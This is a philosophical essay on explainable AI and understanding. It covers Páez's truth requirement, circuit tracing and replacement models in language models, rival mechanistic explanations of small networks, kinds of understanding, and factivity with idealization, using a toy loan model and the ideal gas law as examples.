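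Neither side adopts Woodward's theory, although Páez says it would have been the more natural choice for his opponents. Erasmus and colleagues don't adopt it because Woodward wants explanations to be deeper or more satisfying than those the older models provide, and they don't think such virtues should decide whether something is explainable. But one can accept the causal part of Woodward's theory without requiring explanations to be satisfying.

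Páez also worries that claims about what would have happened need a fully specified causal model, which XAI methods rarely have. The objection is fair for claims about a loan applicant. Getting a better-paid job might also change the applicant's address and debts, and a method that varies income alone ignores this. The objection doesn't apply to claims about what happens inside the network, because the network specifies how every later value depends on the earlier ones.

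None of the three objections shows that a true account of an output is impossible. The remaining problem is that no person could understand the account. Schuster and Boge say that the most faithful explanation is ultimately a complete description of the model, which is too complex for people to understand. They adopt Anders Søgaard's formulation of the problem, which, like LIME's formula, balances a description's accuracy against its size. If size is ignored, the best description is the full list of weights. Giving more importance to brevity makes the best description shorter and usually less accurate.

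Someone with the weights can still find out what the network would do in any given case by running it, but the computer then does the calculation. If understanding requires a person to grasp the explanation, as Strevens holds, the list of weights does not by itself give anyone understanding. Erasmus and colleagues use "interpretation" for the further step of turning one explanation into a more understandable one. Both sides therefore agree that people need an explanation shorter than the list of weights. Whether a shorter explanation can also be true depends on what researchers find inside networks.

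### How circuit tracing works

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* compares its methods to the strategies life scientists use to discover the functional organization of complex systems. Schuster and Boge likewise place it close to causal-mechanistic explanation. Unlike users of LIME, researchers in this field read and alter the values inside the network.

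One of the most developed methods for explaining a neural network comes from the AI company Anthropic. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applies it to two language models, a small one with 18 layers and the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In most layers, attention moves information between positions in the text, and then a block of ordinary neurons processes the result. Both add their output to the residual stream, a list of running totals that later layers take as input.

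Single neurons make poor units for an explanation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to do the work of the neuron blocks with more readable parts called features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the neuron block at that layer and every later one. In symbols, with x(k) for the residual stream at layer k:

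a(k) = JumpReLU( E(k) · x(k) )

ŷ(m) = D(1→m) · a(1) + D(2→m) · a(2) + … + D(m→m) · a(m)

The first line gives the activity a(k) of the features at layer k. E(k) is a table of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The second line uses further learned weights D to add up the contributions of all features up to layer m. The result, ŷ(m), is an estimate of the output of the original neurons at layer m. Training reduces the squared difference between the estimate and the original output, and also penalizes active features so that few are active at once. The largest transcoder for the small model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on an average token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, with about 235 active.

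Ameisen and colleagues use the term "replacement model" for the original model with its neurons replaced by the transcoder. It keeps the original attention layers, but its other parts are features that people can try to label by looking at the texts that activate them.

To study one prompt, researchers build a second version, the local replacement model. They fix the attention patterns at the values the original model produced on that prompt and add a correction wherever the transcoder's estimate was wrong. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes this as adjusting the reconstructions by their error to preserve the original outputs.

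They use the local model to draw a graph of which features influenced which others. The strength of an arrow is the activity of the source feature times the weight that connects it to the target, so a feature with activity 2 and a connecting weight of 0.6 contributes 1.2. The contributions to a feature add up exactly to its total before the threshold. The graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so they prune it, which typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. They group similar features by hand and label the groups. Finally, they suppress or boost some of the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the predictions from the graph.

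When Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph has parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the sum, and another works out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. The researchers then reversed the activity of the features for a number ending in 6, and the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same and the last digit was the one that 9 plus 9 would give, which fits the graph. But when they did the same to the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91 rather than the 92 that 6 plus 6 would suggest.

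### How well the replacement matches the original

The largest replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts on which the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence, to exclude trivial cases, so the figure does not estimate agreement on ordinary text. Even so, a replacement that predicts a different token on half of these prompts can't count as a true account of the whole model.

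The corrections guarantee that the local version matches the original's outputs perfectly, so the match is no evidence that it is a true explanation. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local version to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. The linear surrogate for the loan model was the same kind of approximation.

Interventions provide better evidence. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When the researchers disturbed the local model and the original in the same way, the resulting changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

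Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their method. Asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly chose (B), 1945. The graph attributes the answer "B" to a feature that responds to the text after "(b)". It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer, because that step runs through attention, which the method holds fixed. In another test the model refused a garbled request for password-stealing software, and almost everything in the graph at the garbled words was uninterpretable error. By default the graphs also leave out inactive features, even when the model gave its answer because a feature was suppressed. Features can also be mislabelled. In the addition study, where the researchers could check a feature against every pair of numbers, they found that a feature they had taken to mean any sum ending in 5 was actually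 for "6 plus 9".

A more basic problem is that a replacement could match every output and still work differently from the original. The loan model multiplies the applicant's ratings x and y. Suppose that someone proposes instead that it computes

( (x + y)² − (x − y)² ) / 4

This formula always equals x times y. For the applicant at (3,3) it gives (36 − 0) / 4 = 9, and for the applicant at (2,5) it gives (49 − 9) / 4 = 10. It is a surrogate with perfect fidelity for all 36 applicants, but it describes the mechanism falsely because the loan model never squares anything. Only someone who looked inside the model or changed its intermediate values could tell the two apart.

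Ameisen and colleagues accept that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned different mechanisms from the original model's, and they describe a suspected case. When the model completed an analogy between capitals and countries, separate transcoders for each layer showed a chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next, some of which also exchanged activity with Denmark features. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features at the first layer, which misrepresents the original model if that exchange occurs in it.

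The training penalty may encourage such shortcuts. It depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes, which is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths in each layer. A feature that writes one unit into each of two layers has a combined length of about 1.4, whereas the lengths of two equally active features that write one unit each total 2. Other things being equal, the penalty is lower for one early feature that does two jobs than for two features in sequence, whichever arrangement the original network uses.

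### Rival explanations of the same network

Tampering with intermediate values rules out some false accounts, but more than one may remain. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. They trained the networks on simple logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Procedures with different steps can compute XOR and always give the same answer. One checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks whether the first is true without the second or the second without the first.

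Researchers commonly look for a mechanism in one of two ways. They may first find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then interpret it. They score a circuit by how often its answers differ from those of the whole network. Or they may start with an algorithm and look for places in the network that could carry out its steps. They usually test these by taking an internal value from a run on one input, inserting it into a run on another, and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

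Both approaches produced several perfect explanations. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, Méloux and colleagues found several circuits that computed XOR without error, and several valid interpretations of a given circuit. They also tried only two candidate algorithms, and each passed the insertion test perfectly in more than one place. The explanations differed in more than emphasis, because they had fixed both what was to be explained and how an explanation could simplify it.

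This revives Páez's worry about identifiability in a better form, because the weights of these networks were known exactly and the tests still failed to single out one algorithm. One response is that only one of the rival accounts is true and the tests are too weak to find it. Another is that there may be no further fact about which algorithm such a network "really" runs once every weight and every effect of an intervention is known. The experiments don't decide between these responses, but they show that passing the usual tests is not enough to establish that an account is the true one.

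Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation needs to be unique. A pragmatist could accept any explanation that lets people predict or control the network. Someone who thinks that understanding requires a single explanation would need stricter criteria, or several kinds of test at once. It is also unclear how far results from the tiny networks they studied carry over to language models, for which nobody can list all the candidate explanations.

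The question was still open in 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists "Interpretation vs. Truth" and "The Proxy Fidelity Problem" among the field's open problems. One difficulty it describes with sparse autoencoders, which are closely related to transcoders, is that their features vary with the random starting point of training. The survey also lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of the approach, and reports recent calls for claims that other researchers can reproduce and could in principle refute.

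### Partial truths and idealized models

An explanation can be true without being complete. A biologist's account of how cells make proteins omits most of what happens in a cell, but that doesn't make it false. The traditional condition requires only that the explanans be true. Suppose someone asks why Haiku's answer to 36 plus 59 ended in 5. A true partial explanation is that certain internal features respond to numbers ending in 6, and that reversing them in the original model changes the last digit of the answer but not the tens digit. The evidence for this comes from intervening on the model itself, so the claim would still hold if the replacement model turned out to be wrong in many other ways.

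The graph as a whole is an idealized model, in much the same sense as a model of a gas whose molecules have no size. It treats attention as fixed, although attention in the original network responds to the input. It also uses features that the original does not contain as separate parts, and it drops the weaker influences. The researchers knowingly accept these inaccuracies because they make the graph easier to study. Unlike with most post-hoc surrogates, researchers can test the graph's individual parts against the inside of the network, and they have found some parts accurate and others inaccurate.

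Páez's premise is therefore too strong as stated. The weights and the input already give developers a complete, true account of every output, and researchers have used interventions to produce short, true accounts of parts of some computations. But for large language models, nobody has yet produced an account that is true, covers a whole computation and is short enough for a person to follow. His argument still works with this weaker premise, provided that people need to understand more about a model than the parts for which true explanations exist.

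## Understanding why, understanding a system and understanding a function

How much of a model people need to understand depends on what they want to know about it. A rejected applicant may ask why the bank refused the loan. An auditor may ask how the lending model works, and a bank manager may only need to know what it is for and how its decisions vary with the ratings. Philosophers and psychologists distinguish kinds of understanding that roughly match these interests.

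### Understanding a system

In *Understanding*, Grimm (2009) starts from the grammar of the word "understand". "Mary understands that her class starts in an hour" means little more than that she knows it. "Mary understands the New York City subway system" attributes objectual understanding, which is understanding a system or subject matter by grasping how its parts depend on one another. "Mary understands why the coffee spilled" attributes understanding-why, which concerns a particular fact or event.

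Epistemologists, philosophers who study knowledge, define objectual understanding in similar but not identical ways. For Jonathan Kvanvig, a person must grasp the "explanatory and other coherence-making relationships in a large and comprehensive body of information". Linda Zagzebski speaks of grasping "relations of parts to other parts" and perhaps to the whole, and thinks a map or diagram can replace a series of propositions. For Grimm, the object of understanding is a system with "parts or elements that depend upon one another in various ways". John Greco calls objectual understanding "knowledge of a system of dependence relations", which makes it a special kind of knowledge, whereas Kvanvig and Zagzebski want to distinguish it from knowledge.

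All four definitions require more than knowing facts. A commuter might know the opening date of every subway station but not how to get home when a line closes. Objectual understanding also comes in degrees. *Beyond explanation* proposes that people understand a phenomenon when they grasp a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of the dependence relations around it, and that a more accurate and comprehensive model gives them a better understanding.

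It is less clear whether someone who understands a system grasps the system itself or a representation of it. In 2009 Grimm leaned towards a representation, because people can understand Greek mythology, which corresponds to no real system, and because an understanding can be inaccurate, whereas a subway system can't be. In *Understanding as knowledge of causes* (2014), he concluded instead that the primary object of understanding is the actual causal relationships in the world. On the earlier view, an applicant who has mastered the linear surrogate for the loan model understands something, though her understanding may be more or less accurate. On the later view, she understands the loan model only to the extent that she grasps how its score actually depends on the ratings.

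### Knowing why and understanding why

Some philosophers, including Kvanvig, reduce understanding-why to knowledge. On this proposal, Mary understands why the coffee spilled if and only if she knows a correct answer to the question "Why did the coffee spill?"

Grimm objects that a person could know why something happened and still not understand it. Suppose a reliable witness tells her that the coffee spilled because someone's knee jostled the table. She knows why it spilled, but she might be unable to say whether a harder knock would also have spilled it, or whether it would have spilled with no knock at all. Páez describes a man who has often heard in serious news reports that greenhouse gases are warming the earth. He knows why it is warming, but he has never thought about the mechanism and cannot say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted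 on the scale of Krakatoa in 1883.

Most people who heard about the jostled table could answer the further questions, because they have seen many cups and tables. Few people know enough about the atmosphere to answer similar questions about the climate. An opaque model is more like the climate, because an applicant has no everyday experience with lending models that would fill in what the bank's letter leaves out.

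Many philosophers since Aristotle have nevertheless held that understanding why something happened is simply knowing its cause, and Khalifa holds that understanding is knowledge of explanations. They can accept these examples by replying that the man who watches the news doesn't know enough yet. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, builds on a logic that shows what the extra knowledge might be. It represents knowing why and understanding why as

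∃t K(t : φ)

∃t₁ ∃t₂ K(t₂ : (t₁ : φ))

Here φ is the fact to be explained, K means that the person knows what follows, and t : φ means that t explains φ. In the first line, there is something that the person knows to explain φ. In the second, there is also something, t₂, that the person knows to explain why t₁ explains φ. For example, let φ be the bank's refusal of the applicant at (3,3), and let t₁ be the fact that both her ratings were 3. If she knows only that her ratings explain the refusal, she knows why the bank refused her. To understand why, she also needs to know that they explain it because the model multiplies the ratings and requires a product of at least 12, which is t₂.

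Wei turns this contrast into a scale. Knowing why is the first level, or minimal understanding, and the second corresponds roughly to everyday understanding. Higher levels represent scientific understanding, and a person with ideal understanding would meet the standard at every level. Which level counts as understanding depends on the setting. A child who says that the sun's gravity keeps the earth going round may understand why the earth orbits the sun by classroom standards but not by those of an astrophysics seminar. Wei's logic can also express that a developer understands a refusal better than the applicant does, though it doesn't determine what makes one standard more demanding than another.

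A further explanation doesn't fully solve the problem, because the applicant could also learn t₂ from a letter. If she can't multiply, she will know that the rule explains the refusal but won't be able to say what difference a rating of 4 would have made.

### Grasping as an ability

For this reason, many philosophers say that a person who understands must also grasp the explanation, and they treat grasping as an ability. Stuart (2025) describes this approach in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* and associates it with Alison Hills, among others. On his description, people must see how the explanation accounts for the fact well enough to draw new inferences and answer questions about closely related cases. Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski equate understanding with being able to say what would have happened if things had been different, what would happen if someone changed them,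 and how to bring about a desired change. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) also defines understanding for the field in terms of human abilities.

Henk de Regt emphasizes the skill of using a theory to build models of particular phenomena. What scientists find intelligible therefore depends partly on their training and the period they work in. In the seventeenth century, they generally thought a theory of mechanics was intelligible only if bodies acted by contact. In the eighteenth, after the success of Newton's theory of gravitation, they treated action at a distance as the paradigm.

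Philosophers who equate understanding with knowledge can accept that people who understand something have certain abilities. Khalifa grants that even minimal understanding requires some abilities, but no special ones. To know an explanation, a person must have the concepts in it, and having a concept means being able to use it correctly. An applicant who can't multiply doesn't fully have the concept of multiplication, so on this view she may not know the explanation in her letter. The two sides then disagree mainly about whether the ability is part of understanding or only comes with the knowledge.

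The ability account also has a difficulty, because anyone who can run the loan model can correctly answer every question about what different ratings would have done by typing them in. If that counted as understanding, everyone with access to a computer system would understand that system. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski speak of drawing inferences, and a person who reads a result off a screen hasn't drawn one. But Ylikoski also calls understanding a behavioural concept and says that correct performance is what counts, however the person achieves it. To keep both claims, one has to specify what help the person may use.

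### Whether people can understand one output by itself

Grimm argues that understanding-why and objectual understanding are more alike than they appear from the grammar, although the first concerns a single event and the second a whole system. A person who understands why the coffee spilled grasps what made the difference between its spilling and its staying in the cup. She therefore grasps how one thing depends on another, as does a person who understands the subway. Grimm suggests that the object of understanding-why is a "mini" structure that represents how a few elements depend on one another.

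Páez goes further and concludes that there is no genuine distinction between understanding-why and objectual understanding. To understand why something happened, a person must be able to say what would have happened under different conditions. That ability largely depends on understanding the larger body of knowledge to which the event belongs. For example, understanding why the planet is warming largely depends on understanding the atmosphere. Understanding-why is therefore objectual understanding on a local scale, and a person must understand a model to some degree to understand one of its decisions.

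The argument doesn't establish how much of the model that is. Suppose the bank's software refuses everyone under 18 before it runs the model. A seventeen-year-old who learns this understands why the bank refused her. She can say that better ratings would have made no difference and that the age rule would not have stopped her a year later. She doesn't know whether the model would have approved her, but that would have been a different decision. Creel's example of a program that stops at once and prints an error message is similar.

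These cases fit Grimm's view, because the seventeen-year-old understands a small structure made up of her age, the rule and the refusal. But they show that "some degree" of understanding can be very little when a separable part of the system settles the case. In the loan model, by contrast, a single multiplication and a comparison with 12 settle every case, so the applicant at (3,3) can hardly understand what settled hers without understanding how the model works in general. In a large neural network, thousands of weights may contribute to one output, and researchers have to find out whether a small part of the network settles it. How much of a model a person must understand therefore depends on how the model is built, as well as on what understanding is.

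Páez also doubts that people can reach even local understanding by changing inputs and watching what happens. He says that they only form generalizations "with a very weak inductive base", and that true counterfactual reasoning depends on knowing how the model works. If the applicant at (3,3) tries (4,3) and (3,4), she gets a score of 12 each time. She might conclude that a point always adds three and wrongly expect approval at (2,5). Páez is right that her generalization is weak. But what she learned about (4,3) and (3,4) is true and concerns how the bank would have treated her with different ratings, so denying that it is counterfactual knowledge seems too strong. In his later chapter, Páez objects more carefully that people learn from such methods how to change an output but not why it changes. The applicant knows that one more point would be enough, but not that it adds three to her score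 because her other rating is 3.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, judges an XAI method by whether it provides understanding-why. He regards the people affected by the decisions as the most important stakeholders, and they usually have one decision to understand. If Páez is right about the reduction, these people will also need some grasp of the model, so the two philosophers disagree less than their terms suggest. Their standards still differ for an auditor, because a method could explain every refusal well to the applicant concerned without explaining the lending model to anyone.

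The loan model shows how someone could get from one to the other. Its linear approximation is 3x + 3y − 9 at (3,3), 6x + y − 6 at (1,6), and x + 6y − 6 at (6,1). Each applicant who receives one of these learns roughly what a point of x or y is worth to her. An auditor who collected all 36 could notice that a point of x is always worth the applicant's y, and a point of y her x, and conclude that the model multiplies x by y. The auditor would have the same information as the 36 applicants together, but would understand the system only after relating the pieces to one another, as Kvanvig's definition requires.

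### Functional understanding

An alarm clock beeps because a circuit has connected the buzzer to a power source, and also because its owner set it to wake her at seven. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo and the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld use an example like this to distinguish mechanistic understanding, which concerns parts, processes and immediate causes, from functional understanding, which concerns functions, goals and purposes. A person can have functional understanding while paying no attention to the mechanism. Páez reports evidence that people often favour functional reasoning and seem to find it less demanding. Lombrozo and Nicholas Gwynne found that people who understand a property through its function are more likely to expect it in other things with the same function.

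Functional understanding includes a standard of success. Someone who knows what an alarm clock is for knows that one set for seven has failed if it stays silent, which the circuit diagram alone doesn't show. Páez applies the notion to AI and includes both a model's purpose and how its decisions vary with its inputs. A person can know one without the other. Someone may know that a lending model is meant to identify people who will repay, and so recognize that refusing a reliable borrower was a mistake, without knowing which ratings improve an applicant's chances. LIME shows users which inputs mattered, but they must still decide whether the model should depend on them.

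The table compares what four people could work out about the loan model, which currently approves scores of 12 or more.

| What the person has | Does the bank approve (4,3)? | Does it approve (2,5)? | Would it still approve (2,6) if it raised the pass mark to 13? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's reason, that the ratings were too low | cannot say | cannot say | cannot say |
| The line 3x + 3y − 9 | yes (correct) | yes (wrong) | yes (wrong) |
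| A list of all 36 verdicts | yes (correct) | no (correct) | cannot say |
| The multiplication rule | yes (correct) | no (correct) | no (correct) |

The person with the list has complete information about how the verdicts vary with the ratings, and makes no mistakes as long as the model stays the same. To answer the last question, she would have to discover the rule behind the list.

Páez thinks that XAI researchers who aim only at functional understanding are partly giving up on explaining why a model does what it does, and are treating it like an oracle whose reliability people accept without understanding it. His main argument concerns dataset shift, where the data a model is used on differ from the data it was trained on. A model may have found patterns that held in the past but will not hold in future, and its past accuracy doesn't reveal this. Páez concludes that people need at least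 a local objectual understanding of a model to be confident in it. He also thinks developers are more likely to tailor functional accounts to what users like and expect, which makes those accounts prone to oversimplification and bias. Finally, he thinks nobody can assign blame for a harmful decision if they know only that the model was usually right.

The first and last of these arguments count against relying on accuracy alone, but they are weaker against methods that show how outputs depend on inputs. Páez classes LIME as functional, yet LIME exposed the text classifier's reliance on the word "Posting". Anyone who saw LIME's list of words could predict trouble with messages from another source without looking inside the classifier. Knowing the mechanism doesn't always help, either. A person who knows that the loan model multiplies x by y still doesn't know whether the ratings will predict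 repayment after a recession. Fleisher discusses this gap under Emily Sullivan's term "link uncertainty", which means not knowing how a model's components relate to the features of the world that it tracks. To predict the effects of changed data, people need to know what the model relies on and why that used to correlate with the right answer.

Páez concedes that functional understanding is enough for many owners and users, such as those of systems that recommend books or films. He doesn't say the same of developers, who have to repair the system when it fails.

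Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, also allow that a little understanding may be enough. They separate comprehension, or knowing that something is so, from enabledness, or knowing how to do something, and hold that each can be shallow or deep. In one example, a short program prints the song about 99 bottles on a wall. A person with shallow enabledness can make it start at 77, while someone with deep enabledness can rearrange it so that it no longer prints "1 bottles". They note that people often want only a single fact or action, and that a long explanation can annoy them.

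But they also think that know-how without comprehension has a limit. A person who can't program may run a script and even adapt it slightly, with help from colleagues or a web search, but she can't go much further until she learns what the commands mean. This supports a narrower version of Páez's complaint, that functional understanding works in familiar cases but fails in new ones.

In his later chapter, Páez brings functional understanding closer to his own proposal. He says that the relation between a surrogate and the model it approximates should be "seen in functional terms", and that people who understand function can manipulate a model's features to get the result they want. He still prefers global surrogates to single counterfactuals, because a decision tree shows users how several features combine. But he now requires a surrogate only to capture the similarities its users care about,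 which it can do without reproducing the model's mechanism.

### Understanding as skill

Stuart treats skilled use as a kind of understanding in its own right. He holds that people have pragmatic understanding of a system if and only if they have the skills to manipulate it robustly and successfully to achieve their goals, and deserve credit for having gained those skills. A skill differs from an ability because people learn it and have some control over when to use it. Slightly better eyesight doesn't give someone more understanding, but a radiologist who has learned to find tumours in X-rays understands something other people don't, even if she can't state her method.

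John Bengson, who named this kind of understanding, identifies it with an intellectual grasp of a method, including how each step leads to the next. Stuart replies that the skill often comes before this grasp. Luana Poliseli studied ecologists for four years and found that they often developed the relevant skills before anyone had made the method explicit. Stuart also argues that if grasping an explanation is itself a skill, people need some pragmatic understanding to have either of the other kinds, at least in science.

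Suppose a loan broker has spent years submitting applications to the bank and has learned which ones to hold back until a client's weaker rating improves. She has pragmatic understanding of the lending model, although she doesn't know about the multiplication. The requirement that a person deserve credit for the skill is harder to justify. A second broker who acquired the same skill without effort would predict and influence the model equally well, and it is odd to say that he understands it less because he didn't work for it. Stuart calls some such effortless cases a "deviant" kind of understanding, which suggests that credit matters more for praising people than for deciding what they understand.

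Stuart's account also separates skill from correct belief. He thinks chemists who skilfully controlled and measured combustion had pragmatic understanding, even if they thought they were studying phlogiston. Similarly, the broker could believe that the bank adds the two ratings and makes exceptions for lopsided applicants, and her clients would do just as well.

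## The strict truth requirement and the problem of idealization

The broker who wrongly believes that the bank adds the two ratings can still help her clients get approved, and Stuart would credit her with pragmatic understanding. It is harder to say whether she has objectual understanding of the lending model. If objectual understanding requires truth, her mistake may rule it out, but philosophers disagree about what must be true.

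### What factivity means

Knowledge is factive in an exact sense: if a person knows that p, then p is true. Nobody can know that the bank adds the ratings, because it multiplies them.

"The broker understands the lending model" contains no p. What she understands is a system, and systems are neither true nor false. Anyone who calls objectual understanding factive therefore has to specify what must be true. There are at least four candidates:

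- the fact explained, so that nobody can understand why the bank refused a client it actually approved
- every claim in the person's account of the system
- only the central claims in that account
- the counterfactuals the person draws from it, meaning her conclusions about what would have happened if things had been different

Suppose the broker wants to understand why the bank refused her client at (3,3). The bank did refuse him, so the fact she is explaining is true. But her account centers on the false belief that the bank adds the ratings. Because she makes exceptions for clients at (1,6), (2,5), (5,2) and (6,1), she still gets the right verdict for all 36 pairs of ratings. Her counterfactuals about verdicts are therefore true, at least until the bank changes its pass mark.

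Few people would drop the requirement on the fact explained, since nobody can understand why a refusal happened if it never did. The dispute concerns the other three requirements. Doyle, Egan and colleagues (2019), in *Non-factive Understanding*, clarify it by separating the object of understanding, which is what a person understands, from its basis, which is whatever provides the understanding. Strict factivism requires everything in the basis to be true, while moderate factivism requires this only of the central claims. Doyle and colleagues know of nobody who has endorsed the strict view for the ideal gas law, the most discussed test case. The philosophers who come closest to the strict view argue that the false assumptions in science either lie outside the basis or are not really false.

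### Why explanations have to be true

Hempel's traditional truth condition requires the statements in an explanation to be true. Some philosophers think that explanation relates things or events instead of statements. Páez notes that, for them, the condition is that the things exist and the events occurred.

The truth requirement is meant to exclude theories like Ptolemy's astronomy and phlogiston theory. A weaker condition, that the explanans be well supported by the available evidence, would imply that phlogiston explained fire in 1750 and stopped explaining it a few decades later, although fire had not changed. It is more natural to say that chemists thought they had an explanation and were wrong.

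Everyday speech supports Hempel too. It sounds almost contradictory to say that a house burned down because of faulty wiring but the wiring wasn't faulty. Doyle and colleagues grant this, but doubt that the truth condition applies in science, where researchers regularly idealize and may use "explain" differently. They cite a 2012 experiment that suggests scientists do use the word differently. This is weak evidence against Hempel, because a defender of the truth condition can reply that scientists sometimes speak loosely, as everyone does when saying that the sun rises.

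### The house fire and the bridge

Duncan Pritchard used a similar house fire to argue that understanding-why is factive. A man believes that vandals burned down his house, when the real cause was faulty wiring. Pritchard thinks the man clearly doesn't understand why it burned down. His story may be detailed and coherent, with a suspect and a motive, but it will mislead him into thinking that a higher fence would have saved the house, when he needed to have the wiring repaired.

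Páez reports that virtually all epistemologists regard understanding-why as factive, even if they allow some falsehood in objectual understanding. The house fire example supports this view but doesn't show how much has to be true. The man is wrong about the only cause he cites, so he fails the truth requirement whether it covers every claim, just the central claims or just the counterfactuals. Suppose he correctly blames the wiring but thinks the fire started at 2 a.m. when it started at 3 a.m. Most people would probably say that he understands why the house burned down. A strict factivist can agree, but only by denying that the man's belief about the time is part of his understanding.

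Páez replies to Pritchard with two other cases. An engineer uses Newtonian physics, which is strictly speaking false, to investigate why a bridge collapsed. An economist successfully explains a sudden rise in inflation with a macroeconomic model that cannot be literally true. Páez finds it hard to believe that using a false theory keeps the engineer from understanding the collapse. He concludes that the factivity of understanding-why is defensible only in simple cases, where people can give a complete analysis of the relevant causes, and becomes doubtful when they need models and idealizations. He thinks machine learning is one of the harder cases.

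Whether the bridge is an example of false understanding depends on what the engineer's understanding consists of. Suppose she concludes that the traffic put more load on a corroded beam than the beam could carry. That conclusion can be strictly true even though she used Newton's laws to reach it, because their errors are far too small to affect the comparison. For a lorry travelling at 30 metres per second, relativity changes the momentum by about five parts in a thousand trillion. She seems to have drawn a true conclusion from a false theory, which a strict factivist can accept.

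On the ability accounts of grasping, she needs more than this conclusion. She must also be able to say whether the bridge would have stood with a thicker beam or lighter traffic, and she would use Newton's laws for that too. But those answers will also be true. She doesn't have to believe that the laws hold exactly, only that they are accurate for bridges to far more decimal places than she needs. That belief is true and supports all of her calculations.

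The economist's case is harder, because the errors in a macroeconomic model may be large. Suppose the model treats all households as one household with perfect information, and the economist concludes from it that a cut in interest rates caused the inflation. If other evidence confirms this, the model may only have helped her find a true cause. If the model is her only evidence, we can call her explanation successful only by assuming what the example was supposed to show. A better counterexample would use an assumption that scientists know to be false, that a successful explanation relies on, and that no true statement can obviously replace. Philosophers usually cite the ideal gas as an example.

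### The ideal gas as a test case

The ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure P, volume V and temperature T to the number of moles n, a measure of how many molecules there are. R is a constant. For one mole of carbon dioxide in one litre at 300 K, or about 27 °C, the law gives

P = nRT / V = (1 × 0.08314 × 300) / 1 ≈ 24.9 bar

The van der Waals equation corrects the law with two constants, a for the attraction between molecules and b for the space they take up. For carbon dioxide, standard values are about 3.64 for a and 0.0427 for b, in units of litres, bars and moles:

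P = nRT / (V − nb) − an² / V² ≈ 24.94 / 0.9573 − 3.64 ≈ 22.4 bar

The space the molecules take up raises the pressure by about 1.1 bar, and their attraction lowers it by about 3.6 bar. The difference between the two equations' results shrinks quickly as the gas becomes more dilute.

| Volume of one mole at 300 K | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 litre | 24.9 bar | 22.4 bar | 11% |
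| 10 litres | 2.49 bar | 2.47 bar | 1% |
| 100 litres | 0.2494 bar | 0.2492 bar | 0.1% |

The van der Waals equation is usually more accurate, but it is idealized too. To derive it, physicists treat molecules as having perfectly hard cores and replace the pull of each molecule's actual neighbours with an average pull that depends on the density of the gas.

The ideal gas law itself makes no claim about molecules, and for dilute gases it is very nearly true. Doyle and colleagues point out that philosophers have often confused the law with the assumptions behind it. They treat the law as the object of understanding and look for the falsehood in its derivation, which runs roughly as follows:

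Z = Σ e^(−E/kT)

Z = V^N · f(T)^N / N!

P = kT · d(ln Z)/dV = NkT / V

Z adds up all the states the gas can be in, weighted by their relative probabilities. E is the energy of a state, k is a constant, and N is the number of molecules. To get from the first line to the second, physicists assume that the molecules do not interact. Each molecule can then be anywhere in the container, wherever the others are, so each contributes a factor of V. The function f(T) collects everything that depends only on temperature. The last line follows by calculus and is the ideal gas law, because Nk equals nR.

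Real molecules do interact. Doyle and colleagues add that assuming they don't is inconsistent with the rest of the theory, because without some interaction a gas could not settle into equilibrium and would have no well-defined pressure or temperature. But if physicists leave the assumption out, the derivation fails at the first step. They therefore seem to understand why dilute gases obey the law by using an assumption they know is false. Philosophers who want to keep the truth requirement have explained this in several ways.

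### Flagging what makes no difference

According to Strevens, an idealization is really a true claim about what makes a difference, though it looks like a false claim about the world. When physicists set the long-range forces between molecules to zero, they are saying that these forces make no difference to whether the law approximately holds. Setting an irrelevant factor to zero is an especially vivid way to show that it is irrelevant. At a hundred litres, attraction and molecular size together change the pressure by only a tenth of a percent, which supports his view.

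Strevens may not be a strict factivist. He also holds that an idealized model can be better than a model containing only truths about difference-makers, because it helps scientists grasp why some things matter and others don't. Doyle and colleagues therefore count him as a non-factivist. They reconcile his remarks by distinguishing acceptance from belief. A physicist accepts that molecules do not interact, in that she uses this claim as a premise for a particular purpose, but she believes only that their interactions make no difference. A strict factivist could say that only the belief belongs to her understanding.

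The account works only if idealizations don't distort anything relevant. According to *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, the usual strategy is to justify distortions one at a time by showing that each affects only irrelevant features. *Models Don't Decompose That Way* objects that many idealizations distort features that make a difference, and that many models cannot be separated into accurate and inaccurate parts.

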